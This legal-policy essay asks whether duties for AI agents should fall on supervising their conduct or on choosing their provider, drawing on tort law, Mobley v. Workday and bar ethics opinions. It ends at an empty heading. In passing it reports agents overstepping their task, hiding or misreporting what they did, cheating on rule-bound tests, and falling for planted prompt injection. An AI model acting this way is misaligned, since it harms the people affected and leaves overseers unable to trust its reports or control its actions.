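# Should oversight duties attach to an AI agent's conduct or to the choice of its provider?

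## Who supplies, deploys and answers for an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with limited human input. (In law, "agent" usually means a person who acts for someone else, but here it means the software.) Most businesses, professionals and public bodies that use AI agents get them from another company. The law can require these users to choose that company carefully, to monitor what the software does, or both. Courts, legislators and professional bodies have not settled on which to require.

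In an example adapted from the Oregon State Bar ethics opinion *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), a law firm puts an AI agent on its website and gives it the goal of winning clients. A visitor describes a dispute with a former employer. The agent collects her details, drafts an engagement letter setting out the terms on which the firm would represent her, and emails it to her. No lawyer has read her enquiry, checked whether the firm already acts for the employer, or decided to take the case. The opinion warns that she might reasonably believe she now has a lawyer. In Oregon a lawyer-client relationship depends on that reasonable belief, so the firm may owe duties to a person it never chose to represent.

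### The parties and what each controls

Four parties are involved in the letter. The model developer trained the AI model the agent runs on. The provider built and supplies the intake product around that model. The law firm is the deployer, which puts the agent to work under its own authority. The visitor is the affected outsider, who has no contract with the two technology companies and may not know they exist.

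| Party | What it can change | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that shape every response; the release of new versions | Its own test results; little of the law firm's practice |
| Provider | Product design: the tools the agent can use, the built-in limits, what the logs record | Its own code and often activity on its servers; little of the firm's internal rules |
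| Deployer (the law firm) | Instructions, permissions, approval steps, whether the agent runs at all | Whatever logs the provider makes available, and its own outbox; not the weights |
| Affected outsider (the visitor) | Only what she types or uploads | The conversation and the letter |

Real supply chains are often longer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, adds platform companies and the makers of the tools that agents call. It also notes that one organisation can hold several roles. A law firm that builds its own intake agent is both its provider and its deployer, and OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and also supplies the agent.

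That kind of integration is the exception. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models, and most of the other products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The index describes an agent that a business sets up on a provider's platform as a "joint product", because neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributes. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, HubSpot's system picks the model and the customer decides whether an action needs approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

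How much of an agent's activity users can see also varies widely. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. These counts come from public documents and exclude specialised legal products, so the seller of a legal intake agent may show paying customers more or less than these figures suggest.

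UK regulators call the resulting difficulty the "many hands problem", in which accountability fragments along the supply chain. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of four of those regulators, suggests that model developers could build the means for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, providers could adapt them to particular risks, and deployers could oversee and report on the agent in use. Deployers would then depend on providers, and providers on developers, so a law firm using an agent, for example, could not review its logs unless the provider had designed the product to keep them.

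### Choosing, watching and paying

A duty of selection requires reasonable care in choosing whom or what to rely on. The law firm would meet it mainly through supplier vetting, which consists of questionnaires, audits, references and certificates. A duty of supervision requires watching and correcting the conduct of whoever or whatever does the work. The firm would meet this duty through conduct monitoring, which covers logs, approvals, sampling, alerts and the power to stop the agent.

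Both ideas have counterparts in American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Gabison and Xian (2025) apply them to AI agents in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. A firm is liable for negligent selection if it fails to take reasonable care in picking the agent and that failure harms someone else. It is liable for negligent supervision if its failure to monitor or control the agent reasonably leads to harm.

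How much supervision is reasonable depends on the stakes. Gabison and Xian would expect more of it for an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials than for one that books a holiday. Dayos, a software company whose practice IMDA describes, similarly sorts its internal IT requests by risk. Its agent handles password resets without an engineer, and a reviewer samples the records every two weeks. An engineer must approve riskier fixes before the agent makes them, and the agent may not make security changes. By that standard, an engagement letter should at least require approval, because it is hard to take back.

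The two duties differ in whether they make the law firm examine its provider or the agent's conduct. They don't divide neatly into selection before the contract and supervision after it, because vetting can continue for as long as the contract does. The firm might keep vetting its provider by reading security reports every quarter and asking for a fresh certificate every year, without ever opening a conversation between the agent and a visitor.

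Under liability without fault, a party pays for harm even if it chose and supervised well. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, and strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, however careful it was. It is debatable whether an AI agent fits either pattern. Gabison and Xian note, for instance, that software has features of both a product and a service, and that American courts treat the classification as a question of fact.

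Arguments about AI oversight often conflate what a party must do, who pays after harm, and who enforces the rule, but settling one of these does not necessarily settle the others. A rule that made the law firm pay for every letter sent in error would give it a reason to read letters before they go out, but would not require it to. A disciplinary body can sanction a lawyer for careless supervision even if nobody was harmed. A contract can make the provider pay instead of the firm without changing the firm's professional duty.

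A company can also have to answer to several regulators for a single agent, even if it has satisfied one of them. The DRCF imagines a retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, applies loyalty discounts and arranges refunds. The data protection regulator might look at how the assistant uses customer profiles, and the financial regulator might step in if it recommends store credit. The communications regulator could get involved if the assistant searches other websites, and the consumer authority could act if it obstructs refunds.

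### Provider, model and act

"Overseeing the AI" can mean overseeing a provider, a model or an individual act. The law firm chooses the provider, either the firm or the provider may choose the model and its version, and the agent then sends a letter to a visitor. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied let the customer choose among models from different developers, so a firm could vet its provider thoroughly and then run the product on a model it had not vetted.

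Test results show why approving a model is not enough to ensure that it follows the rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with set rules and counted how often they cheated by taking a forbidden shortcut or going outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% of its 475 runs. Three OpenAI models, with the same number of runs each, had higher rates: 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. But even Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in about 43 runs, and a buyer who picked it for its low rate could not know in advance which runs those would be.

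AISI observes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model which pursues a goal by unauthorised means may also cause harm in real use. That concern applies to client intake, although intake is too different from hacking exercises for the percentages to carry over.

### Six kinds of failure

The visitor's unwanted letter could have reached her by quite different routes:

- A fault in the supplied product: the firm switches on a setting that requires a lawyer's approval, and a bug in the provider's software lets letters through anyway.
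- Wrong permissions or configuration: the firm allows the agent to send email when permission to write drafts would have been enough.
- Instructions that outsiders plant in material the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection: a visitor uploads a document with hidden text telling the agent to issue a letter at once.
- A change after approval: the firm tests the agent in March, and in June the provider moves it to a new model version that sends what the old one left in drafts.
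- An unrequested action beyond the task: the software works as built and nobody asked for a letter, but the agent sends one because it helps to win the client.
- A false or incomplete report: the agent marks the enquiry "passed to a lawyer" when it has passed it to no one.

This list sorts failures mostly by cause, whereas *AgentDoG2* (2026), a study of risks in long agent tasks, classifies them strictly by observable actions and outputs. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), one code covers an action that was correct in every detail except that the agent never obtained a required confirmation. That code fits the engagement letter fairly well, if the letter itself was in order, but it leaves open why the confirmation was missing. The cause matters for assigning a duty because the firm could have corrected its own permissions in a minute but could not have repaired the provider's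 software. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) similarly traces an agent's use of a forbidden tool to one of two causes, misconfiguration or a manipulated prompt.

Harm can also have more than one cause. An agent that oversteps its task does little damage if it can only write drafts. If it sends a letter nobody requested, the causes may include both the agent's action and the firm's mistake in giving it permission to send letters.

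A one-time check can miss changes made after approval. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, cites a software package for agents that had 15 clean releases before a later one added code to siphon off email. Inspecting any of those 15 releases would not have revealed the code.

In documented incidents, AI agents that overstep often misreport what they did as well. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. It scores each for overreach, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, and for deception, the steps the agent took to hide what it did. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of 44 cases involve both. METR chose some of the cases because they were interesting, so this proportion can't be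 used to estimate how common the combination is in ordinary use. But a law firm that supervises its agent by reading the agent's own summaries may not learn that it has overstepped. A false report can be as simple as marking an unsolved task complete, a case listed in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

An agent can overstep its authority without concealing anything. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether workplace agents respect the limits of their authority, in 6,246 runs of its hardest tasks. The agents looked something up before acting in more than 99% of runs. When they failed, it was because they acted before they had the evidence that mattered or never reached it, and rarely because they misjudged the evidence they had. An intake agent would make a similar mistake if it opened the visitor's file but not the record showing whether a lawyer has accepted the case. A log entry reading "records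 checked" would be true, but a supervisor would have to ask which records were checked for the entry to be useful.

IMDA lists sending communications, deleting data and making payments as irreversible actions that may need a human's approval first. A lawyer who reads the log the next morning will catch the engagement letter, but by then the visitor may have stopped looking for another lawyer. Requiring approval before sending would prevent that, but a lawyer would have to review every letter. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale and warns that reviewers tire and come to trust the system too much. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that conventional monitoring will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

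Vetting costs less per letter, since one investigation of the provider can serve for thousands of them. But the firm does much of it before the agent deals with any visitors, and the firm cannot tell from a provider's good record what the agent will do with the firm's own instructions and permissions. The choice between the duties therefore depends on which of the six failures each duty catches, what it costs, and whether it catches them before the letter goes out.

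## Careless choice and careless supervision in tort and agency law

Courts have long had to decide who pays when someone working for another person injures an outsider. Lawyers in civil-law countries such as Germany, where private law rests mainly on a code, use two Latin terms for the ways the person who used the helper can be at fault. *Culpa in eligendo* is fault in choosing, as when a shop owner sends out a delivery driver without checking for a licence. *Culpa in vigilando* is fault in supervising, as when the owner hears that a licensed driver speeds and does nothing. In both cases, the owner is liable for its own carelessness. If it chose and supervised the driver well, an injured pedestrian has no claim against it on either ground.

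### Two rules in the German Civil Code

Section 831 of the German Civil Code (BGB) combines the two. Anyone who uses another person to perform a task (the principal) must compensate outsiders whom that helper unlawfully harms while performing it. The principal avoids liability by proving that it took reasonable care in selecting the helper and in providing any equipment or direction it was required to give. German courts also expect continued supervision. Alternatively, the principal can prove that the harm would have happened even with proper care. Placing the burden of proof on the principal helps the injured person, who seldom knows how a business hires or supervises its staff.

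The causation defence could matter a great deal for AI agents, if § 831 applied to software at all. Suppose the law firm's intake agent handles a thousand test enquiries correctly, then sends a visitor an engagement letter that no lawyer has approved. The firm might argue that reasonable testing would not have caught such a rare failure. That defence is weaker if a simple approval step would have stopped the letter.

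Careful selection is no defence under § 278, which applies where the principal already owes the injured person something, usually under a contract. The principal is then liable for the fault of anyone it uses to perform that obligation, as if the fault were its own. Section 278 also covers independent businesses, whereas § 831 covers only helpers who take the principal's instructions. A removal company that promises to move a piano is therefore liable if its subcontractor carelessly drops it.

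The University of Texas School of Law's *§ 278 BGB (Haftung für den Erfüllungsgehilfen)*, a collection of case summaries, includes a 1911 decision whose outcome depended on whether § 278 or § 831 applied. A customer had bought goods in a shop and went to look at linoleum. An assistant pulled two rolls aside, and they fell on her and her child. She never bought any linoleum, but the court held the shop liable under § 278 because preparing for a sale had already created a legal relationship in which each side owed care for the other's health and property. The court thought it unjust to leave her with only § 831, under which the shop could have tried to avoid liability by proving that it had chosen its assistant well.

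A visitor who asks a law firm for help is much like the linoleum customer, because she too is preparing to make a contract. But § 278 concerns the fault of persons, and German scholars disagree about whether courts should extend it to autonomous software. The provider is a legal person, so its fault could be attributed to the firm if the firm uses it to perform duties owed to the visitor, but § 278 usually doesn't cover a company that only supplies equipment.

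### The American rules

In the United States, the main rules appear in the Restatements, which are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They are not statutes, but courts often adopt them. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a client who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for physical harm that the contractor causes. If a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, the roofing company pays, not the homeowner. The company decides how to do the work, so it can best prevent the accident, insure against it and include the cost in its price.

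Section 411 makes an exception for negligent selection. The client is liable if it failed to take reasonable care to hire a competent and careful contractor, either for work that is dangerous without skill or to perform a duty that the client owes to outsiders. The injured person must also show that the shortcoming that made the choice careless caused the harm. If a roofer drops a tile on someone, a homeowner who overlooked the roofer's history of dropping tiles could be liable, but overlooking the roofer's unpaid taxes would probably not be enough. Section 411 is the closest American match for *culpa in eligendo*, but it covers only physical harm. A visitor who stops looking for another lawyer and misses a filing deadline suffers a financial loss, and would have to rely on other rules about negligence or legal malpractice.

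Under § 414, a client that keeps control over part of the work is liable for using that control carelessly. The official comments require more than a general right to stop the job, inspect it or receive reports. The client must keep enough control over the method that the contractor is not free to work in its own way. By analogy, a firm that can only switch its agent off looks like an ordinary client, but one that writes the agent's instructions and decides which emails need approval has kept control of part of the work.

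Some duties are non-delegable, which means that they stay with the client no matter whom it hires, and careful vetting is no defence. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a car's brakes failed because a mechanic had overhauled them badly. The driver had no reason to doubt the mechanic, but the California Supreme Court held the driver liable for the mechanic's negligence because the duty to keep the brakes in order could not be delegated. Courts treat a duty as non-delegable when, for example, a statute imposes specific safety precautions or the work is especially dangerous.

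The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* uses "agent" in its ordinary legal sense, to mean a person who acts on a principal's behalf and under its control. Under § 7.05, a principal is liable for harm that its agent causes if the principal was negligent in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. "Retaining" links choice to supervision, because an employer that learns of misconduct and keeps the worker in the same job has made a new choice with better information. A law firm makes a similar choice if it leaves its AI intake agent running after a first unauthorised letter.

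Section 7.07 adds vicarious liability for employees' torts, on which American and German law differ. If a shop assistant carelessly drops a roll of linoleum on a stranger in the street, an American employer is liable however well it chose and supervised the assistant. A German employer could escape liability under § 831 by proving that it had taken proper care.

### How control sorts the cases

Whether a worker counts as an employee depends mainly on control. Section 7.07 treats an agent as an employee if the principal has the right to direct how the agent does the work. In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on hiring software, Chang (2026) stresses that the right is enough even if the employer rarely uses it. A company with the right to tell its accountant how to do the accounts is the accountant's employer even if it never does so. An agency relationship alone requires less control, and Chang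 cites a federal appeals court that contrasted the "minimal level of control" behind such a relationship with the "much more significant and intrusive" right that turns an agent into an employee.

A client who hires a contractor for a result and leaves the method to them owes mainly a careful choice, because choosing is most of what the client can do. An employer can change the method at any moment, so it is liable for the conduct itself. Some helpers, such as outside sales agents, fall between the two. A sales agent of this kind follows the principal's instructions on price but otherwise runs a separate business. The principal must take care in choosing and instructing the agent, but is not usually liable for the agent's bad driving on the way to a meeting.

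AI agents are hard to classify as employees or contractors because the law firm, the provider and the model developer each control part of what the intake agent does. The agent looks like an employee if one emphasizes the firm's control, but like a contractor if one emphasizes the control held by the provider and developer.

### The agent as a contractor's service

The argument for comparing the agent to a contractor's service runs as follows:

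1. A client that leaves the method of work to an independent contractor owes mainly care in choosing the contractor.
2. An AI agent's dispositions, meaning how it tends to respond to a given instruction, depend on its model's weights and on the product around the model.
3. The model developer and the provider fix both, and the deployer can neither inspect nor change them.
4. The deployer is therefore buying a service whose method it leaves to others, and it owes mainly care in choosing the provider.

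The argument works well for one of the six failures that could have produced the visitor's letter, a bug that lets letters go out unapproved even though the firm has switched on approval. The firm used the control it had, and only the provider could have fixed the bug. If the provider had a record of such bugs and the firm never asked about it, the firm was careless in choosing the provider. Otherwise the firm is like the homeowner who hired a reputable roofer.

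Premise 2 leaves out the law firm's own influence on the agent's conduct. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026), an AI's objectives come from a mixture of training, system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives the software), user prompts and accumulated memories, and no human fully controls or observes that mixture. The firm wrote part of it when it gave the agent the goal of winning clients. If the firm had instructed the agent to collect the visitor's details and stop, the same model might not have produced a letter. The firm, not a contractor, also decided to let the agent send email.

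The model update in June is harder to classify. The provider made the change, which supports the contractor analogy, but the product the firm carefully chose in March behaved differently. A homeowner does not normally have to interview new roofers when the company changes its crew halfway through the job. But a roofing company has its own duty to manage its crew, and the homeowner can expect the new roofers to understand that they are there to mend the roof. A firm that knew about the update and did not retest the agent has less excuse.

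Clients escape liability for contractors partly because the injured person can sue the contractor instead. A court that excused the law firm by analogy to a contractor's client would therefore expect the provider to answer for its own negligence. The visitor would then have to prove that a company she has never dealt with was careless in a design she has never seen.

### The agent as an employee

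The rival argument starts from what the deployer controls:

1. An employer answers for its employees' conduct because it has the right to control how they work.
2. The deployer sets the agent's tasks, tools and permissions, can require approval for its actions and can switch it off.
3. A right to control counts even if nobody uses it, so a deployer that lets its agent run unattended still has control.
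4. The deployer should therefore answer for what the agent does in the course of its tasks, as it would for an employee.

The employee analogy fits the unrequested letter better than the contractor analogy does. Under § 7.07, employees leave the scope of their employment only when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve the employer. The letter served the firm's aim of winning clients, so it was within the scope of the work even though nobody asked for it. Planted instructions can be treated the same way, because an employee who falls for a fraudster's forged request is usually still doing the employer's job.

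Vicarious liability has never depended on perfect control. Employers pay for harm caused by their employees even when those employees disobey them. This is one reply to the possible objection that premise 2 overstates the deployer's control over an AI agent. The deployer can require approval only if the provider's software enforces it, and the agent may not follow instructions. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, models broke explicit rules in roughly one run in ten.

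The more serious difficulty is that the deployer shares control with two other companies. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about borrowed workers. When a staffing agency lends a worker to another business and the worker injures someone, courts look at which of the two could control the conduct that caused the injury, and sometimes hold both liable. In the case of the intake agent, that approach would make the firm liable for the email permission and the provider liable for the approval bug. It suits software that neither company controls alone, but it requires evidence of what caused the letter, and the visitor has little access to that evidence.

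### Whether software has a tort to pass on

Both analogies treat the agent's work as though a person or a business had done it. Vicarious liability in particular requires a tort by the employee, for which the employer then answers. Only a legal person can owe a duty and breach it, and software is not a legal person, so the intake agent commits no tort for which the firm could be vicariously liable. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* supports this objection by treating computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody expected.

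The objection applies to negligent hiring and supervision as well as to vicarious liability, because many American courts require a tort by the employee for those claims too. German law avoids part of the difficulty because § 831 requires the helper to have acted unlawfully but not to have been at fault. A court would therefore not have to find that the software was careless, though it would still have to find that the software was "another person".

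The objection succeeds against applying the employee rule literally. The visitor can still have a claim, however, because the firm can be careless with a tool as well as with a worker. A driver is liable for careless driving even though a car cannot commit a tort. Likewise, the firm can be negligent in choosing the product, setting its permissions or ignoring its logs.

The visitor loses the protection of liability without fault. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to outsiders. Suppose the firm chose a reputable product, required approval and sampled the logs, but a letter still went out. Under negligence law, the visitor would bear her own loss. If a receptionist had negligently sent the same letter, the firm might have had to pay. A firm could then reduce its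 liability by replacing the receptionist with software, which is hard to justify to the visitor.

Courts or legislators could close this gap by asking whether the agent's act would have been a tort if an employee had done it. Arbel and his co-authors propose a more ambitious change, an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name, so there would be a legal person to commit the tort. Its owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted changes. He also distinguishes a driver who chooses an autonomous car from a patient who does not know that a hospital is using AI on them. The visitor is more like the patient, since she had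 no say in the firm's choice of software.

### Mobley v. Workday

Another way to avoid the objection is to focus on the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to collect and screen applications. None succeeded. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

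Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the leading decision in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a company can be such an agent when employers delegate to it functions they traditionally perform. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday. It made no difference that software rejected them, because earlier courts had looked at the function and not the method. Lin added that the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be the agent of an employer who used it to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, since the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

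The agent in this ruling is Workday, a company, so the problem of legal personality does not arise. Lin also explained why holding the employers responsible might not be enough. She described a vendor that sells employers a tool, knowing but not telling them that it screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would lack the intent required for a claim of intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

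The ruling is narrow, however. Lin was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whatever their purpose. Her reasoning also depends on the words "any agent" in the discrimination statutes, and the visitor to the law firm's website has no such statute to rely on. Employers still cannot escape liability by handing hiring to someone else. The ruling allows claims against Workday as well, but it does not settle how carefully employers must vet the company or monitor its software.

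Control is also a difficulty here, because employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them in real time, which makes Workday look like an independent contractor. Chang replies that employers keep the right to control Workday, because they can end the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and override individual decisions. That may well be enough for agency, but several of these powers resemble the general rights to stop and inspect work that do not amount to retained control under § 414. Lin relied on the point that Workday was not alleged to be under its customers' tight control. *Mobley* therefore supports treating a provider as an agent in its own right much more than treating it as the deployer's employee.

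When software only makes recommendations, Chang would treat its vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override it, because the vendor then in effect makes the decision. The vendor would not be an agent if recruiters treated the output as one consideration among several. On this view, supervision can affect who is responsible for a decision, as well as whether anyone catches a mistake. An intake provider would look like a toolmaker if lawyers read each draft letter properly, and like a decision-maker if they approved the letters unread. Chang adds that a biased recommendation that drives a decision can remain unlawful even after a person endorses it. Chang would not extend the theory to a developer that merely publishes a model's weights, because the employer has delegated nothing to it.

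In May 2025 Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which allowed other applicants to join. Workday then challenged the claim's legal basis. In January 2026, HR Dive reported, it argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, a position that two federal appeals courts outside California have taken. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on June 22 Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest amendments to the lawsuit. She allowed claims under California law because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software uses details such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. Workday calls the claims false and denies that its tools make hiring decisions.

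In its most recent filings, Workday disputes that applicants can sue as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On November 10 the company opposed certification of nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants, and asked Judge Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of them. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

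Workday also argues that its customers switch on and configure the features themselves and that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. This argument is close to the employee analogy, but here a provider is using it to place responsibility on deployers. Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday in fact acted as the employers' agent, or that its software discriminated against anyone.

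## What lawyers must supervise when the assistant is software

The engagement letter could cause the firm trouble beyond the visitor's lawsuit. American lawyers must also follow rules of professional conduct, which each state adopts, usually through its highest court. The state can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks them. One rule requires lawyers to supervise helpers who are not lawyers. Its drafters had secretaries, paralegals and investigators in mind, and bar associations disagree about what it requires when the helper is an AI agent.

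### Rule 5.3 and the word "assistance"

Most states base their rules on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes and updates. Model Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers whom a lawyer employs, retains or works with. A firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures that give reasonable assurance that a nonlawyer's conduct will be compatible with lawyers' professional duties. The lawyer who directly supervises the nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the conduct is compatible with those duties.

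This is much narrower than vicarious liability. A lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct only if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or, as a manager or direct supervisor, learned of it in time to limit the damage and failed to take reasonable action. If a well-trained receptionist gossips about a client once, the lawyer has not necessarily broken the rule, though a lawyer who hears about it and does nothing probably has.

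In 2012 the ABA changed "nonlawyer assistants" in the rule's title to "nonlawyer assistance", on the advice of a commission that had studied how technology and globalisation were changing legal practice. The obligations stayed the same, but the ABA added comments on nonlawyers outside the firm, such as a document management company, a scanning service or an internet service that stores client information. A lawyer who uses such a service must make reasonable efforts to ensure that it does the work in a way that fits the lawyer's professional duties. The effort required depends on the nonlawyer's education, experience and reputation, the kind of work, the terms that protect client information, and the law of the place where the work is done. The lawyer should also give the service suitable directions. If the client picks the service, lawyer and client should ordinarily agree on which of them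 will monitor it.

Much of this comes from ABA Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008), on sending legal work to outside companies, including companies abroad. The opinion suggests checking references, investigating backgrounds, asking about hiring, and reviewing the security of the company's premises and computer network, and perhaps how it disposes of its rubbish. It recommends a personal visit in some cases. It also says the lawyer should oversee the project once it is under way, so even this early advice on outsourcing combined a duty to choose the provider carefully with a duty to supervise its work.

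It is less clear whether Rule 5.3 covers an AI agent. "Assistance" is a broad word, and the storage example shows that the ABA was already considering services that computers perform. But the rule still refers to a "nonlawyer" and "the person's conduct". A storage company is a legal person and its software is not, a difference that also causes problems when applying vicarious liability to AI agents. A bar association that wants lawyers to supervise an agent can apply the rule to the company that supplies it, borrow the rule's standards by analogy, or rely on a different rule. Oregon, Florida and California have each relied on a different one of these approaches.

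### Oregon: the vendor or the chatbot?

Formal Opinion 2026-208, which the Oregon State Bar approved in February 2026, allows lawyers to use chatbots and AI agents for marketing and client intake if they understand the technology and put safeguards in place. Its section on supervision begins with Oregon's version of Rule 5.3 and soon turns to outside companies. Lawyers who outsource work to third parties, such as chatbot vendors, must ensure that those third parties perform competently and protect confidential information. The opinion mentions reference checks, vendor credentials, security policies, hiring practices and confidentiality agreements as ways to do this.

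These suggestions closely follow ABA advice that goes back to Opinion 08-451, but the one about hiring practices is less useful for AI providers. Hiring practices mattered when a vendor's staff were going to read the client's documents. An AI provider's staff build the product but don't write the letters, so a law firm can learn little from the provider's hiring about what a visitor will receive.

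*New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar blog, says the Oregon State Bar's opinion applies Rule 5.3 by having the lawyer supervise the service provider, rather than by treating the AI agent itself as the "assistant".

Parts of the opinion support that reading. Its list of relevant rules says Rule 5.3 "may implicate supervisory responsibilities over third parties providing chatbot services", and it never calls a chatbot a nonlawyer. The opinion also says lawyers "must" ensure that the vendor is competent and keeps information confidential, but it calls the steps aimed specifically at autonomous agents only "prudent".

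Other passages are plainly about the software. The vendor passage appears under the heading "Monitoring and Supervision of Chatbot", and the bar writes in an earlier paragraph that the independence of AI agents calls for greater care in supervising them. The sentence hardest to reconcile with a vendor-only reading comes near the end, where the bar concludes from a lawyer's supervisory responsibilities under Rule 5.3 that a lawyer should approve a chatbot's autonomous actions, such as sending an email or a letter. A lawyer who reads a draft engagement letter and decides whether to send it is checking the letter and learns about the vendor only incidentally, even if one could call such approval a way of supervising the vendor's service.

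NWSidebar is probably right that the "nonlawyer" in Oregon's analysis is the vendor, but this doesn't imply that checking the vendor's references is enough. The same post says that lawyers need to monitor the agent's activities, for example so that it doesn't promise services the firm can't deliver.

Much of the duty to watch the chatbot comes from rules other than 5.3. Because Oregon bans misleading statements about a lawyer's services, the opinion says the lawyer should review all of the chatbot's communications and promptly correct any misstatements. Because lawyers owe duties to people who merely consult them, the firm should promptly enter those people into its conflict-of-interest system. The firm would also be prudent to have the software automatically notify a responsible lawyer of any exchange that might have created a lawyer-client relationship, so that the lawyer can either proceed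 with the case or tell the person that the firm will not act. These duties apply whichever party counts as the assistant.

Under the opinion, choosing an agent also includes checking that it can be monitored. Lawyers must take reasonable measures to prevent the tool from making statements that breach their professional duties, which the Oregon State Bar says is possible only if they can monitor and modify its responses. They should therefore learn what controls a product has before they adopt it. On this approach, a firm that bought an intake agent without readable logs would have chosen badly, even if the provider had excellent references. The bar also expects lawyers to repeat the evaluation periodically, because products change, and to look into the other companies whose software the product relies on.

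The opinion leaves open when each kind of check is enough. Reviewing the chatbot's message soon after the visitor has read it is probably enough for ordinary answers about office hours, but an engagement letter needs approval before it is sent because it is hard to take back.

### Florida: standards for people, applied to software

Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) acknowledges that Florida's Rule 4-5.3 defines a nonlawyer assistant as "a person", but says that many of the standards for such assistants are useful guidance for generative AI (AI that produces text or other content). A firm should have policies that give reasonable assurance that the AI's conduct fits the lawyers' own obligations, as it would for staff. Lawyers should review the AI's work in situations similar to those where they would review a paralegal's.

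Even if a third party operates the AI, the bar requires the lawyer to ensure that "its actions", meaning the AI's, are consistent with professional obligations.

The Florida Bar does want lawyers to investigate providers. Following its older advice on cloud computing, it tells them to check a provider's reputation and security, make sure the provider has an enforceable duty of confidentiality, and find out whether it keeps their data. But it treats these checks as part of the duty of confidentiality, and the review of work as part of the duty of oversight. This division is easier to apply than Oregon's because lawyers can learn much more from a provider's contract and security reports about how it handles data than about what its software will write.

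Comparing AI to human assistants also lets Florida apply its existing limits on client intake. An opinion from 1988 lets nonlawyers conduct a first interview if they say they are not lawyers, ask only for facts, and give no legal advice about the case or the representation agreement. Opinion 24-1 calls this guidance especially useful for website chatbots. A lawyer must tell prospective clients that they are talking to an AI program, and should be wary of an "overly welcoming" chatbot without clear disclaimers.

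It is harder to say how much review the analogy requires. Firms don't read every email that an experienced paralegal sends. ABA Formal Opinion 506 (2023), on human intake staff, even lets trained nonlawyers obtain a new client's signature on a fee agreement, as long as the client always has the chance to discuss it with a lawyer first. If an AI agent were just another assistant, a firm might argue that a well-tested one could send standard engagement letters too.

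The argument is weaker than it looks. A paralegal earns that freedom through a record that predicts future behaviour reasonably well, and usually knows when a case is unusual enough to ask about. An agent's record may no longer predict its behaviour once the provider replaces the model. Florida's opinion, written for software that mostly drafts text on request, does not address this difference.

### Lighter checking for legal software

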